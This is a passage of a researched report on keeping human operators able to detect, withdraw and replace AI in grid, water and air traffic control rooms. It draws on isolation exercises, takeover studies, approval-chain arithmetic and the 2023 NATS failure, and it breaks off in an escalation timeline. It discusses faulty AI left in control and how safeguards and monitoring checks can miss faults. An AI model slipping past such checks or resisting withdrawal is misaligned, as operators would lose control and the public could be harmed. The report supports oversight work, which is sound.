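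The players could not rely on data from the grid's computers. Walter Weiss, the programme's manager, gives the example of a display that shows power at a substation that has none, so nobody tries to restore it. One company at first assumed its computers were untrustworthy and sent workers to operate switches by hand. The researchers' monitoring tools bypassed the grid's digital signals and measured physical effects directly. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) adds that phones and other communications ran on local networks not connected to the internet.

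Several of the problems were typical of newly installed software. Some tools worked but presented information in a form that did not suit the grid operators. Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect where electricity was flowing. The researchers also spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary grid anomaly. People who expect sabotage may easily mistake an odd but harmless AI recommendation for an attack too.

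Many tools also needed the researchers who made them to carry out repairs. When a tool failed, the researchers had to wait for a ferry, which delayed repairs by an hour or two. Weiss expected that the wait could be days in a real blackout, because there would be too few specialists to cover all the sites. This finding applies directly to an AI that only its supplier can restart. In *CI Fortify*, the agencies likewise expect companies to compete for the same vendors and incident responders in a crisis.

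The teams had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day, even though they had lost one of the two companies. This is weak evidence that a real company could do the same, because the red team made the attacks harder whenever the players did well, and Defense One describes the players as almost bound to succeed by a narrow margin. Adjusting the difficulty made sense for Weiss's aim, which was to find the limits of the tools.

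By the seventh exercise, in October 2020, three companies had to feed power to one another. Utility volunteers and members of the National Guard operated the tools themselves, which DARPA counts as a key achievement. But some participants joined remotely because of COVID-19, so the exercise tested working without outside connections less realistically than its scenario implied.

The exercises on the island used machine learning to detect intruders. One sensor picked up radio emissions from grid controllers and compared them with the pattern produced by the controllers' normal software. The sensor was not rugged or reliable enough in its first exercise, but by the final one it was sending useful alerts.

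Another tool, GridState, looked for anomalies in network traffic. Craig Miller, whose organisation developed it, describes how it worked in *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (T&D World, 2020). When a circuit breaker received a command, GridState detected the command, measured the voltage beyond the breaker to check whether it was open or closed, and then alerted an operator. The operator could ask the SCADA operator whether the command was genuine. If it was not, a technician could go to the substation and switch the breaker to local control, in which most breakers ignore remote commands. Miller reports that the tool gave an accurate picture in each exercise up to that point, but he gives no error rates.

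The exercises show that a crew can restore power with local communications, independent measurements and people at the switches. None of these accounts describes an AI that controlled the grid or advised operators on running it, so the exercises cannot show whether operators would notice that an AI's advice was based on incomplete data, or how much losing the AI would hinder them.

DARPA also noted that if a company loses its SCADA or energy-management software, engineers may spend weeks building a usable model of the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that builds one in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Because it needs no remote server, a tool like this is a better candidate for use in isolation than a cloud-hosted AI adviser, provided the necessary data is already stored locally.

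The US Department of Energy has continued the exercises as Liberty Eclipse. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes three teams working on a standalone grid with its own communications. Utility staff help arrange the equipment to resemble their own. The 2025 exercise had six scenarios, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025), and participants could make mistakes without penalty. Ronald Navarra of the Guam Power Authority told the American Public Power Association that fast, structured communication between control-room operators and the cyber team was essential to limiting the damage.

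These accounts do not mention an AI adviser either, but the site would be a good place to test one. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a conference talk from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. A utility that already copies its equipment and procedures for Liberty Eclipse could bring its AI as well and have the organisers cut the links to outside networks.

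### Coordination and dispersed sites

A grid company depends on its neighbours, so isolating its control room can create the kind of danger that isolation is meant to prevent. In 2003, the wrong status for a single line was enough to stop the Midwest ISO's state estimator from working properly, and a company that cuts its data links to other grids may lose the status of dozens of lines at once. Its operators, and any AI still running, would then have to manage power flows that partly depend on events they cannot see.

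The agencies accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that isolation will interrupt communication between systems and force staff to work manually, and they ask companies to work through the consequences with affected peers beforehand. They also recommend arranging emergency communications in advance. For the grid company, this might mean agreeing which flows a neighbour will read out by telephone and how often. An exercise can test that arrangement only if the neighbour takes part, because a role-player would not be running another control room at the same time.

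The control room could also keep a few links open. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), allows exemptions where losing a data flow would be unsafe or cause national harm. It recommends protecting these flows with devices such as data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. An outward diode could keep sending the company's readings to its neighbours without giving attackers a way in. It could also send data to a cloud-hosted AI, but the AI's advice could not come back by the same route. An inward diode could deliver a weather forecast, but the AI's inputs would still need checking because a diode does not verify that data is accurate.

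Diodes can also cause problems, because many programs wait for an acknowledgement after they send data and a one-way link cannot carry the reply. *CI Fortify* warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, and it advises companies to seek specialist help.

NCSC also describes cutting off one service at a time. If attackers have broken into the AI supplier's systems, the grid company could block the supplier and keep its links to neighbouring grids. This is much less disruptive than isolating the whole site, but it works only if the company has already separated its connections. On a site where everything shares one network, staff may have to choose between cutting all outside links and leaving them all open.

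A transmission company may have hundreds of substations and rent some of the lines between them from a telecommunications carrier, so cutting every outside network would cut its control room off from its equipment. For such companies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends dedicated fibre where possible and strong encryption where a shared line is unavoidable. Companies should treat the carrier as potentially hostile and use separate encryption devices rather than the encryption built into OT equipment.

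Encryption is a sound defence against spying and tampering, but an encrypted link still fails if the carrier's network fails. The agencies suggest an emergency plan for losing the carrier but leave its contents to the company. They also accept that complete isolation may be infeasible where sites are widely dispersed or the service depends on the internet. Operators in that position should strengthen the boundary around whatever has to stay connected and be able to rebuild vital systems quickly.

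This concession conflicts somewhat with the demand that every plan end in total isolation. A practical target for a dispersed company would be for each site to run safely by itself for a set time after losing the control room. The grid company could test this at one wind farm by cutting its link to the control room and checking whether the local controller reduces output to a safe fixed cap. If the wind farm instead keeps following the AI's last command, the line could overload and nobody in the control room would be able to intervene.

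## How well operators take over when automation fails

When the grid company disconnects its AI from the wind farms, the operators know they have to return to manual control. If the AI fails while still connected, they have to do the same without being notified. Researchers have studied such takeovers for decades, mostly in simulators, with students as participants and automation that followed fixed rules. These studies help explain why people may be slow to take over from an AI, but they don't reliably predict how many seconds or minutes people will need.

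### Why supervising makes people slower

An operator who controls the flow on a line by hand keeps looking at it, because she has to decide what to do next. Once an AI makes those decisions, she can look less often without immediate harm. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the same change in air traffic control, where more automation would leave controllers to monitor for deviations and take over when necessary. Developers often assume that a machine can take over one activity without changing the rest of the job, a belief known as the "substitution myth".

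Supervising an AI can weaken an operator's attention, understanding of the situation, judgement of the AI and manual skill. Each roughly corresponds to a different part of the recovery time, so an exercise can help tell them apart.

| What has weakened | Interval most likely to grow | What an evaluator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to raw readings | Detection | The operator opens the graph of the flow only after an alarm or a telephone call |
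| Picture of the situation | Diagnosis | She has to ask which wind farms the AI has already turned down |
| Judgement of when to trust the AI | Detection and diagnosis | She sees an odd reading and waits for the AI to deal with it |
| Manual skill | Stabilisation | She cuts the output too far, then restores too much |

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what the process is doing, why, and where it is heading. An operator who has just turned down two wind farms herself knows how quickly each one responded and how much output is left to cut. If the AI turned them down, she has to look this up while the power line heats up. Missing information can have a similar effect, as it did for the Halden crews, who lost most of their time in diagnosis.

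Operators benefit from calibrated trust, which means relying on the automation when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it is not. An operator who trusts too much leaves a faulty AI in control, while one who trusts too little keeps switching off an AI that is working properly.

People resume control more slowly when they are doing several things at once or feel no time pressure, according to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. A drifting sensor creates little sense of urgency, so operators may respond slowly to a worsening fault. The review also cites a nuclear study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automation was running and how its parts interacted. Vu and colleagues chose the papers for their relevance to office software, so the review is more useful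 for identifying possible effects than for estimating their size in a control room.

### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation is how much of a task the automation does. It rises as automation moves from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out, and also when automation does more of the work within any of those stages.

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work but make recovery from a failure worse. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) takes this claim from Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack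 effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment from least to most and checked whether performance followed the same order. A score of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after a failure. Rankings don't measure how many seconds people lost, and the −0.34 average is weak enough to allow for exceptions.

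The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to helping choose an action. In a control room, this is the difference between an AI that sorts alarms and one that recommends what to do. GridOptions would already be the second kind, even though operators make every decision. Restricting a controlling AI to giving advice might therefore do less to keep operators alert than managers hope.

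### Six missed conflicts

Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation in a simulated air traffic control task with 204 students, half using each version. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and within 1,000 feet vertically. The students had about an hour of training and manual practice, then worked through three 30-minute scenarios with automation.

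The lower degree of automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which were real conflicts and tell one aircraft in each to climb. The higher degree found the conflicts and moved the aircraft itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, two in each scenario. The screen still showed the automation as active when it missed a conflict.

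Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, to resolve the missed conflicts. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of conflicts they resolved. These results support the lumberjack effect for speed but not for accuracy.

Whether 12 seconds matters depends on the time available. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. For the grid company, which has 25 minutes, 12 seconds would hardly matter. The groups' times also overlapped a great deal. The reported effect size implies that a typical student differed from the group average by about 26 seconds. If the times were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen student with less automation would be faster than one with more only about 63 per cent of the time.

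The averages leave out conflicts that students never resolved, because those have no response time. In an exercise, likewise, a crew that catches two easy faults quickly and misses a hard one can have a better average time than a crew that catches all three, so planners should always report the number of missed faults beside the average.

However, students with less automation also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely, perhaps because the automation highlighted those pairs too. Similarly, an AI in a grid control room that marks every line that could become overloaded might lead operators to turn down wind farms unnecessarily.

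The students resolved one conflict by hand and left the automation running. They did not have to withdraw its authority, decide whether they could still rely on it, or ask anyone's permission. They also faced a failure about every 15 minutes. An operator whose AI has worked well for months would probably take longer to notice its first mistake, so the experiment is better evidence of the difference between the two kinds of automation than of how long a real takeover would take.

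### Workload, fatigue and trust

The simulator paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues averaged the last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with the student's average for the whole session. The table shows how the odds of resolving a missed conflict changed with a one-point rise above the student's session average.

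| One-point rise in | Both groups together | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Odds divided by 1.75 | Divided by 2.02 | Divided by 1.51 |
| Fatigue | Odds divided by 1.40 | Divided by 1.71 | No clear effect |
| Trust | Odds multiplied by 1.36 | Multiplied by 1.54 | No clear effect |

For example, a student who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts has odds of four to one. A one-point rise in workload would divide those odds by 1.75, to about 2.3 to one, so the student would resolve about 70 per cent, or one fewer in every ten.

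Students missed more when they felt busier, even with the higher degree of automation. This does not fit well with one common explanation of the lumberjack effect, which is that automation leaves people with too little to do and their attention drifts. A company that tests takeover only during quiet periods may therefore overestimate how well its operators would perform when busy.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 102 students used the higher degree of automation. They resolved missed conflicts more slowly when their trust rose above their own average, by almost 10 seconds per point of trust among those who already trusted the automation most. In the 2025 study, higher trust went with better accuracy and had no clear effect on speed. The accuracy benefit was clear only for students with less automation, so it does not directly contradict the earlier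 result. However, the slowdown did not reappear among the 102 students in the 2025 study who used the higher degree of automation.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students' trust may have risen as they learned to predict what the automation would highlight. If so, the ratings reflected the students' understanding of the automation as much as their faith in it. Alternatively, a difficult stretch of traffic may have both lowered their trust and made them miss conflicts. The ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

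The group with more automation also trusted it considerably more, although both versions missed the same six conflicts. Automation that quietly moves aircraft may look more capable than automation that highlights harmless pairs of aircraft. Trust ratings are therefore a doubtful measure of whether a crew is ready to take over. In an exercise, operators could instead predict what the AI would do if a certain reading froze, then freeze that reading in the simulator and compare the result with their prediction.

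The fatigue results also differed between the experiments. In the earlier one, students who were generally not tired became about 5 seconds faster for each one-point rise in fatigue. In the 2025 study, fatigue made missed conflicts more likely overall but had no clear effect in the group with more automation. It is too early to set a fatigue score at which an operator must hand over to a colleague.

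Griffiths and colleagues hope that such ratings could eventually help a system adapt to its operators, for example by giving the automation more of the work when they are overloaded. This may be sensible when the automation is working properly, but it could be dangerous during an AI fault, because the system would respond to a struggling crew by giving more authority to the faulty AI. Postponing other tasks or calling in a colleague would be safer.

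Exercise staff could still collect the ratings, which take only a few seconds. They should ask for them at regular intervals, as Griffiths and colleagues did. In that study, only one in five pauses came before a failure, so a pause did not warn the students that one was coming.

### Professional controllers and licensed operators

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to a degraded-mode exercise. Twenty professional air traffic controllers took part at a French civil aviation school in Toulouse, and the researchers analysed data from 17 of them. Each controller handled dense traffic for 24 minutes, with up to three conflicts to solve at once.

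For the first eight minutes, participants had advanced tools, including one that slightly changed aircraft speeds to prevent conflicts. They then worked for eight minutes without those tools, using equipment similar to what controllers use today. In the last eight minutes the tools came back with faults. The conflict solver marked aircraft as managed but left them in conflict, and another tool displayed conflicts that made no sense. The false "managed" label would make a good inject for any control room because it gives the operator a reason to look elsewhere.

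The researchers recorded the controllers' brain activity and had an expert observer rate each phase from 1 to 5. Once a minute, the controllers answered an on-screen question about whether they were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic, and the computer timed their answers. Neither the ratings nor the measures based on brain activity and answering speed differed significantly between the three phases. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation.

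This looks reassuring, but the study did not measure takeover time. Nobody reported how long controllers took to notice a false label or separate the aircraft. The reaction time was for answering the pop-up question, so a controller who sensibly ignored it to deal with a conflict would look slow. The study's performance index has a related problem:

performance index = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) × (1 ÷ reaction time)

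If an expert rates two equally fast controllers at 4, the one who rates himself at 2 scores twice as high as the one who rates himself at 4. Every controller also went through the phases in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a difference.

The middle phase is the most relevant because automation was openly withdrawn. The controllers seem to have coped, at least in the expert's view. But they were going back to familiar equipment after only eight minutes with the new tools, which is too short for manual skill to fade. The result is therefore weak evidence of how operators who have relied on AI for years would cope.

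Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the lumberjack effect has little support in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used non-student participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators.

| Participants | Routine work with more automation | Recovery after a failure | Picture of the situation |
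|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff, on a task outside their expertise | Worse | Not tested | No effect |
| Military staff, on a futuristic task | No effect | Not tested | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Licensed nuclear operators | No effect | No result given | Better |

The nuclear result is an exception. Operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, understood the situation better when more of their procedures ran automatically. One possible reason is that the automation saved them clerical work and left them more time to think about the plant. But the table has no result for how well they recovered when the automation failed.

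The only result on recovery comes from the air traffic controllers. "No effect" in that row means the experiment found no statistically significant difference, which is weak evidence of no effect if few people took part. An experiment would need about 75 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among the 204 students. If each person worked under both conditions, roughly 40 might be enough, depending on how consistently they performed. The Toulouse study had 17 participants. Licensed staff are scarce, so experiments with them are often small and can easily miss an effect of this size.

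Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the degree of automation is a useful scale. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. Several later dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions on and off in many combinations. Control rooms have the same problem. The grid company might take away the AI's control of the wind farms but keep its flow forecast and alarm sorting, and no single level would describe the automation still in use.

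Most experiments of this kind also test one person at a time, but control rooms are run by crews. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether one operator should deal with the automation or the whole crew should share that work, and found no useful answer in earlier research on levels of automation. If only one person follows what the AI is doing, a takeover that begins while that person is on break could go badly.

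Their criticism is strong enough that nobody should use the meta-analysis to predict how a licensed crew will perform, but it does not show that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect. That effect remains a good reason to test takeover, especially for an AI that chooses or carries out actions. The company will have to measure how well its own crews perform.

### A chemical plant with reliable advice

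Studies that do include AI often test something other than how well operators take over when it fails. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23, and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had an ordinary alarm list. The second had paper procedures and software that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtered alarms with procedures on a screen. The fourth had the same tools as the third plus an AI adviser, which detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

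In the first scenario, an automatic pressure control failed and participants had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and they had to switch to a slow backup. The third and hardest began with a cooling fault and brought a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

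In the first two scenarios, the group with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the third, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Error rates did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data to estimate each group's chance of success in the hardest scenario.

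| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus AI | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other, so it remains unclear whether the AI helped when the operators most needed it. Reaction time did not help predict success in either model. The number of alarms and scenario difficulty were much better predictors, which is another reason not to judge crews by speed alone.

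No participant had to take over from the AI. In the first scenario, participants returned to manual control after a conventional controller failed, and they had the AI's help. All the faults were in the plant, and the AI group was meant to receive sound advice throughout.

A companion paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), analysed 47 participants on the same simulated plant, with and without AI. It treated the AI's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and measured error as the gap between a participant's setting and the AI's. The experiment therefore cannot measure how well participants take over from an AI, because someone who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would count as having made a mistake.

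With two changes, the same simulator could measure how well operators take over when the AI fails. First, researchers could let one group use the AI in the first two scenarios and remove it before the third. Comparing this group with people who never had the AI would show whether relying on it had made them worse at working without it. Second, researchers could freeze the pressure reading, so that the AI recommends a setting that would be reasonable if the reading were correct, and time how long participants take to stop following the AI.

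Abbas and colleagues describe a safeguard that such a test should also cover. One part of the AI calculates a range for the setting, and another suggests an exact value. If the value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This could catch an error in one part, but perhaps not a frozen reading that feeds both.

### How often to practise

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash of Air France 447 as an example of skill weakened by automation. But the passage it quotes from the accident report describes pilots who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is a slightly different problem. Operators may lack a skill because they lost it through disuse or because they never learned it. A water company with AI dosing may employ older operators who once chose doses from laboratory tests and need a refresher, as well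 as newer ones who have only watched the AI do it and need a full course.

The airline association IATA advises pilots to practise manual flying regularly, because constant use of automation may reduce their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. "Regularly" could mean every week or every year. There is no well-supported practice interval for operators who work with AI, and an interval from aviation would not transfer easily to a job with different tasks and much more time to act. The Halden crews practised twice a year, but this was only their training schedule, and nobody had shown that it was often enough.

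A company can estimate its own practice interval from its operators' recovery times. Suppose the grid company's operators need 21 minutes to recover just after practising, including eight minutes to stabilise the flow, and have 25 minutes available. If each month without practice adds a minute to stabilisation, they will have no spare time left after four months. Practising every two months would leave them at least two spare minutes.

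To measure how fast operators lose the skill of taking over from automation, a company would have to test different operators one, three and six months after their last practice. Testing the same person each time would not work well, because every test is also practice. With only a few operators the estimate will be rough, so the company should start with frequent practice sessions and lengthen the interval between them only if performance does not decline.

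Some of this practice can take place on the real grid. Once a month, a shift could set the wind farms' output by hand for an hour while the AI only logs what it would have done. The company might lose a little wind power, but it would learn how the operators' decisions compare with the AI's. Some sessions should fall in busy periods because workload affected the students so much. In an hour announced in advance, operators maintain their manual skill but don't practice noticing a fault, so the company would still need simulator runs in which the AI goes wrong without warning.

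## Escalation and approval before AI is switched off

An operator who has practised manual control can still lose time waiting for permission to use it. In the grid company's exercise, getting the duty manager's approval took seven of the 27 minutes, and the line needed action within 25. Software could switch off the AI automatically, or the operator could do it on her own authority and report afterwards.

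The evidence on these arrangements consists of arithmetic, security exercises for the North American grid, and the 2023 failure of a British air traffic system. That system was conventional software rather than AI, but investigators published a minute-by-minute timeline of who called whom.

### Software, operator or manager

Automatic fallback suits faults that a program can recognise. If the company sets a two-minute limit on the age of flow readings, software can check their age continuously and restrict the AI to advice as soon as a reading passes the limit. No one has to make a phone call, and the fallback works even when the shift is busy. CISA and its partners recommend such thresholds.

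A threshold catches only the faults that someone anticipated. If three sensors gave the same false value, they would pass most checks and the AI would stay in control. Thresholds also cause false alarms. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a check that wrongly rejects one sound decision in 1,000 would remove the AI from control about twice a week. Requiring two failures in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms if they were independent, but the cause of the first may well still be present five minutes later. The rule would also leave a faulty AI in control for five more minutes.

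The company also has to decide in advance what the wind farms do after an automatic fallback. Here too, the lesson of Air France 447 is that the software should not hand control back as soon as the readings look normal.

Delegated authority covers much of what a threshold misses, because the operator can act on a substation engineer's telephone call or a suspicion that could not have been programmed. The essay on petrochemical plants recommends this arrangement. But an operator who expects to have to justify the lost wind power to an annoyed manager will probably call the manager first, even if the procedure doesn't require it. An exercise can check this by giving operators written authority, keeping the manager available and counting how many operators call before they act.

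It can be reasonable for an operator to consult a manager or the AI's supplier before switching the AI off. The manager may know that a neighbouring grid is relying on the wind farms that afternoon, or that the AI's odd behaviour results from a change he approved that morning. He is also under less pressure than the operator and may notice that she has misread a display. The supplier might recognise a harmless quirk, or know how to switch off the faulty function and leave the rest running.

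Most of what a supplier knows concerns why the AI went wrong. An operator can withdraw the AI without that knowledge, but the company needs it before giving control back to the AI. It therefore makes sense to require the supplier's advice for restoring the AI but not for withdrawing it. The supplier also has a commercial interest in keeping its product in use, which is another reason not to let it veto a withdrawal.

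### When the AI was right

Switching off an AI that is working correctly can do harm. Suppose heavy rain muddies the river at a water works, and the dosing AI sharply raises the coagulant dose. An operator who has not yet looked at the intake is alarmed by the jump, switches the AI off and restores the earlier dose, which is too low for muddy water. A second person might have prevented this by asking about the weather.

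That second opinion is worth the wait if it corrects mistakes often enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, a crew withdrew the AI about 59 times, nine times correctly and about 50 times by mistake. Suppose a manager has to approve each withdrawal, and refuses 30 of the 50 mistaken requests but also one of the nine correct ones. If an unnecessary withdrawal wastes £5,000 of wind power, the refusals save £150,000. However, the company also leaves a faulty AI in control in one case and reacts more slowly in the other eight. If this adds more than £150,000 to the total cost of those nine cases, the operators should act without approval.

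The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single decision. Immediate withdrawal is the cheaper choice when the probability that the AI is faulty exceeds this figure:

threshold = cost of a wrong withdrawal ÷ (cost of a wrong withdrawal + cost of leaving a faulty AI in control)

If a wrong withdrawal costs £5,000 and leaving a faulty AI in control costs £95,000, the threshold is 5 per cent, so the operator should act on a fairly weak suspicion. If both mistakes cost the same, as they might at the water works during a storm, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Nobody at a console can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one, so the formula is more useful to the managers who write the rules. One control room may need different rules for different AI functions, and perhaps for different weather.

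A manager who approves every request to switch off the AI adds delay without preventing any unnecessary switch-offs. The company can check its call records for this pattern, but it also needs simulator runs in which the AI is working properly and a nervous operator asks to switch it off, to see whether the manager ever refuses for a good reason.

### Three approvers in turn

Some companies may want more than one approval. Suppose the operator has to ask the shift manager, the duty engineer and the supplier, one after another. Each is reachable at once with a probability of 0.8. If one of them is not, finding a deputy takes 10 minutes. The expected added delay is:

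3 × 0.2 × 10 minutes = 6 minutes

The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, if each person's availability is independent of the others'.

| Approvers who cannot be reached at once | Added delay | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | 51.2% |
| One | 10 min | 38.4% |
| Two | 20 min | 9.6% |
| All three | 30 min | 0.8% |

The average delay of six minutes is misleading because the operator either gets straight through or loses at least ten minutes. The grid company had 25 minutes to recover and needed 21, including a one-minute approval. Three one-minute conversations would bring the total to 23 minutes, which is still in time, but a single missing approver would bring it to 33. This chain would therefore miss the deadline in about half of all cases, even though each person in it is usually available.

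Improving approvers' availability helps less than managers might hope. For the whole chain to work without delay 95 per cent of the time, each approver would have to be reachable 98.3 per cent of the time, which is hard to achieve because approvers are sometimes asleep or driving.

It is also doubtful that the three people's availability is independent. A failed telephone network would cut off all three at once, and a public holiday might do the same. In the extreme case, all three are reachable 80 per cent of the time and all three are unreachable the other 20 per cent. The expected delay is still six minutes, and the chance of any delay falls to 20 per cent. But every delay now lasts 30 minutes, and a delay that long is 25 times as likely as it would be if their availability were independent. An average taken from ordinary days would not reveal the difference.

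Changing the procedure helps more than adding telephones. If colleagues help the operator call all three people at once, the expected delay drops to 4.9 minutes even if all three must still agree, because the searches for deputies overlap. If any one of them can approve, she has to wait only when none can be reached. That happens less than 1 per cent of the time if their absences are independent, but 20 per cent of the time in the extreme case where they are always absent together. No calling procedure helps when nobody can be reached, so the operator needs permission to act without approval in that situation.

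The 0.8 is an assumption, and a company can replace it with a measured figure by making test calls at random hours. Sixteen answers to 20 calls would suggest 80 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from about 60 to 90 per cent. The calls should go to the deputies too, since the calculation assumes that a deputy always answers in the end.

### What the grid exercises tested

GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years, is the largest grid security exercise in North America. It regularly tests what happens when people cannot reach one another. After the 2021 exercise, HSToday reported that participants found communications "severely strained", so much that the strain could essentially halt grid restoration.

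The seventh GridEx, in November 2023, came closer to simulating the loss of a trusted control-room tool. Its tabletop exercise for executives and officials involved 75 organisations, according to Security Management's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks*. In the scenario, attackers had compromised software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, while another incident degraded communications across large parts of the United States. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, known in 2003 as the Midwest ISO, then received a ransom demand, its backup systems seemed to be corrupted, and nobody could reach a critical member of its IT staff.

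The approval calculation looks tolerable if suspect software and an unavailable specialist are independent problems, but in this scenario the same event causes both. Remote approval was also fragile. In a separate two-day part of the exercise, where companies tested their own plans, an attack on the corporate remote-access network made it intermittent or unusable. One organisation had chosen a secure system for its executives to share information, but some players discovered during the exercise that not everyone who needed access had it, and a deputy who can't log in can't approve a shutdown.

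Some corporate staff were also uncomfortable with the procedures for grid incidents, and Security Management reports a recommendation to train non-technical personnel in the basics. An approver who does not understand the request will ask questions, and the AI will keep control while the operator answers them. A fixed script would help. The operator could state what the AI is doing, what she intends to do, what will happen if she is wrong, and when she will act if she gets no answer.

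Participants also considered whether the links that carry readings between control centres had single points of failure. The American Public Power Association lists better transmission of critical data between centres among the recommendations. A manager in another building could see the same false readings as the AI and refuse a request to switch it off because everything looks normal.

These findings about communication are useful, but they include no approval times. Industrial Cyber's *E-ISAC releases report on GridEx VII exercise* describes the tabletop as focused on policy-level decisions by senior industry and government leaders. These leaders can discuss who should be allowed to disconnect a system, but they are not the operators who wait at a console for approval.

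The eighth GridEx, in November 2025, involved more than 370 organisations, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC released its report on 2 March 2026. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) summarises the scenario as a sporting event, drones and military threats, which differs considerably from an AI misbehaving on an ordinary shift. The next exercise is due in 2027. Local planners adapt the scenario to their own companies, so a utility with an AI adviser could simulate a compromise of it and time the escalation calls without waiting for NERC to change the main script.

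MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has held a classified tabletop exercise on a long cyber conflict, with about 200 participants from 70 organisations. According to SANS, it focused more on dependencies between sectors than on the problems of any single organisation, so it too is unlikely to show how long a shift waits for a manager.

CISA's 2024 AI tabletop exercises mainly tested information sharing, which a company could do well while its AI was still in control. To test control over the AI, CISA would have needed at least one participant with an AI to switch off and another with the authority to refuse the shutdown.

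### The British flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for British airspace stopped working. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control there, took almost six hours to restore it. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority.

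The software takes each flight plan and extracts the part of the route that crosses the United Kingdom. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two waypoints on the route, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, share the code DVL. When the software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, it matched Deauville's code to the American waypoint, which placed the exit long before the entry. The software detected the contradiction and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too.

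This took about 20 seconds, and nobody had to approve it. The automatic withdrawal worked, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents directly resulting from it. The delay came afterwards, as staff tried to find out what was wrong. The case is therefore better evidence about escalating a fault and restoring a system than about getting permission to switch one off.

NATS had four levels of engineering support: general engineers on site, a system specialist, a design expert and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. On a public holiday, the specialist was on call at home and the design expert was not on the roster. The table shows the escalation from the panel's timeline, with causes of delay from the panel and NATS's own investigation.

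| Time | Elapsed | Step | What delayed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems disconnect themselves | Nothing |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | On-site engineers try to restart the software | They ran checks and tests first |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | They contact the specialist at home | They tried the standard restart first |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The specialist agrees to come in | The team used up the remote options first |
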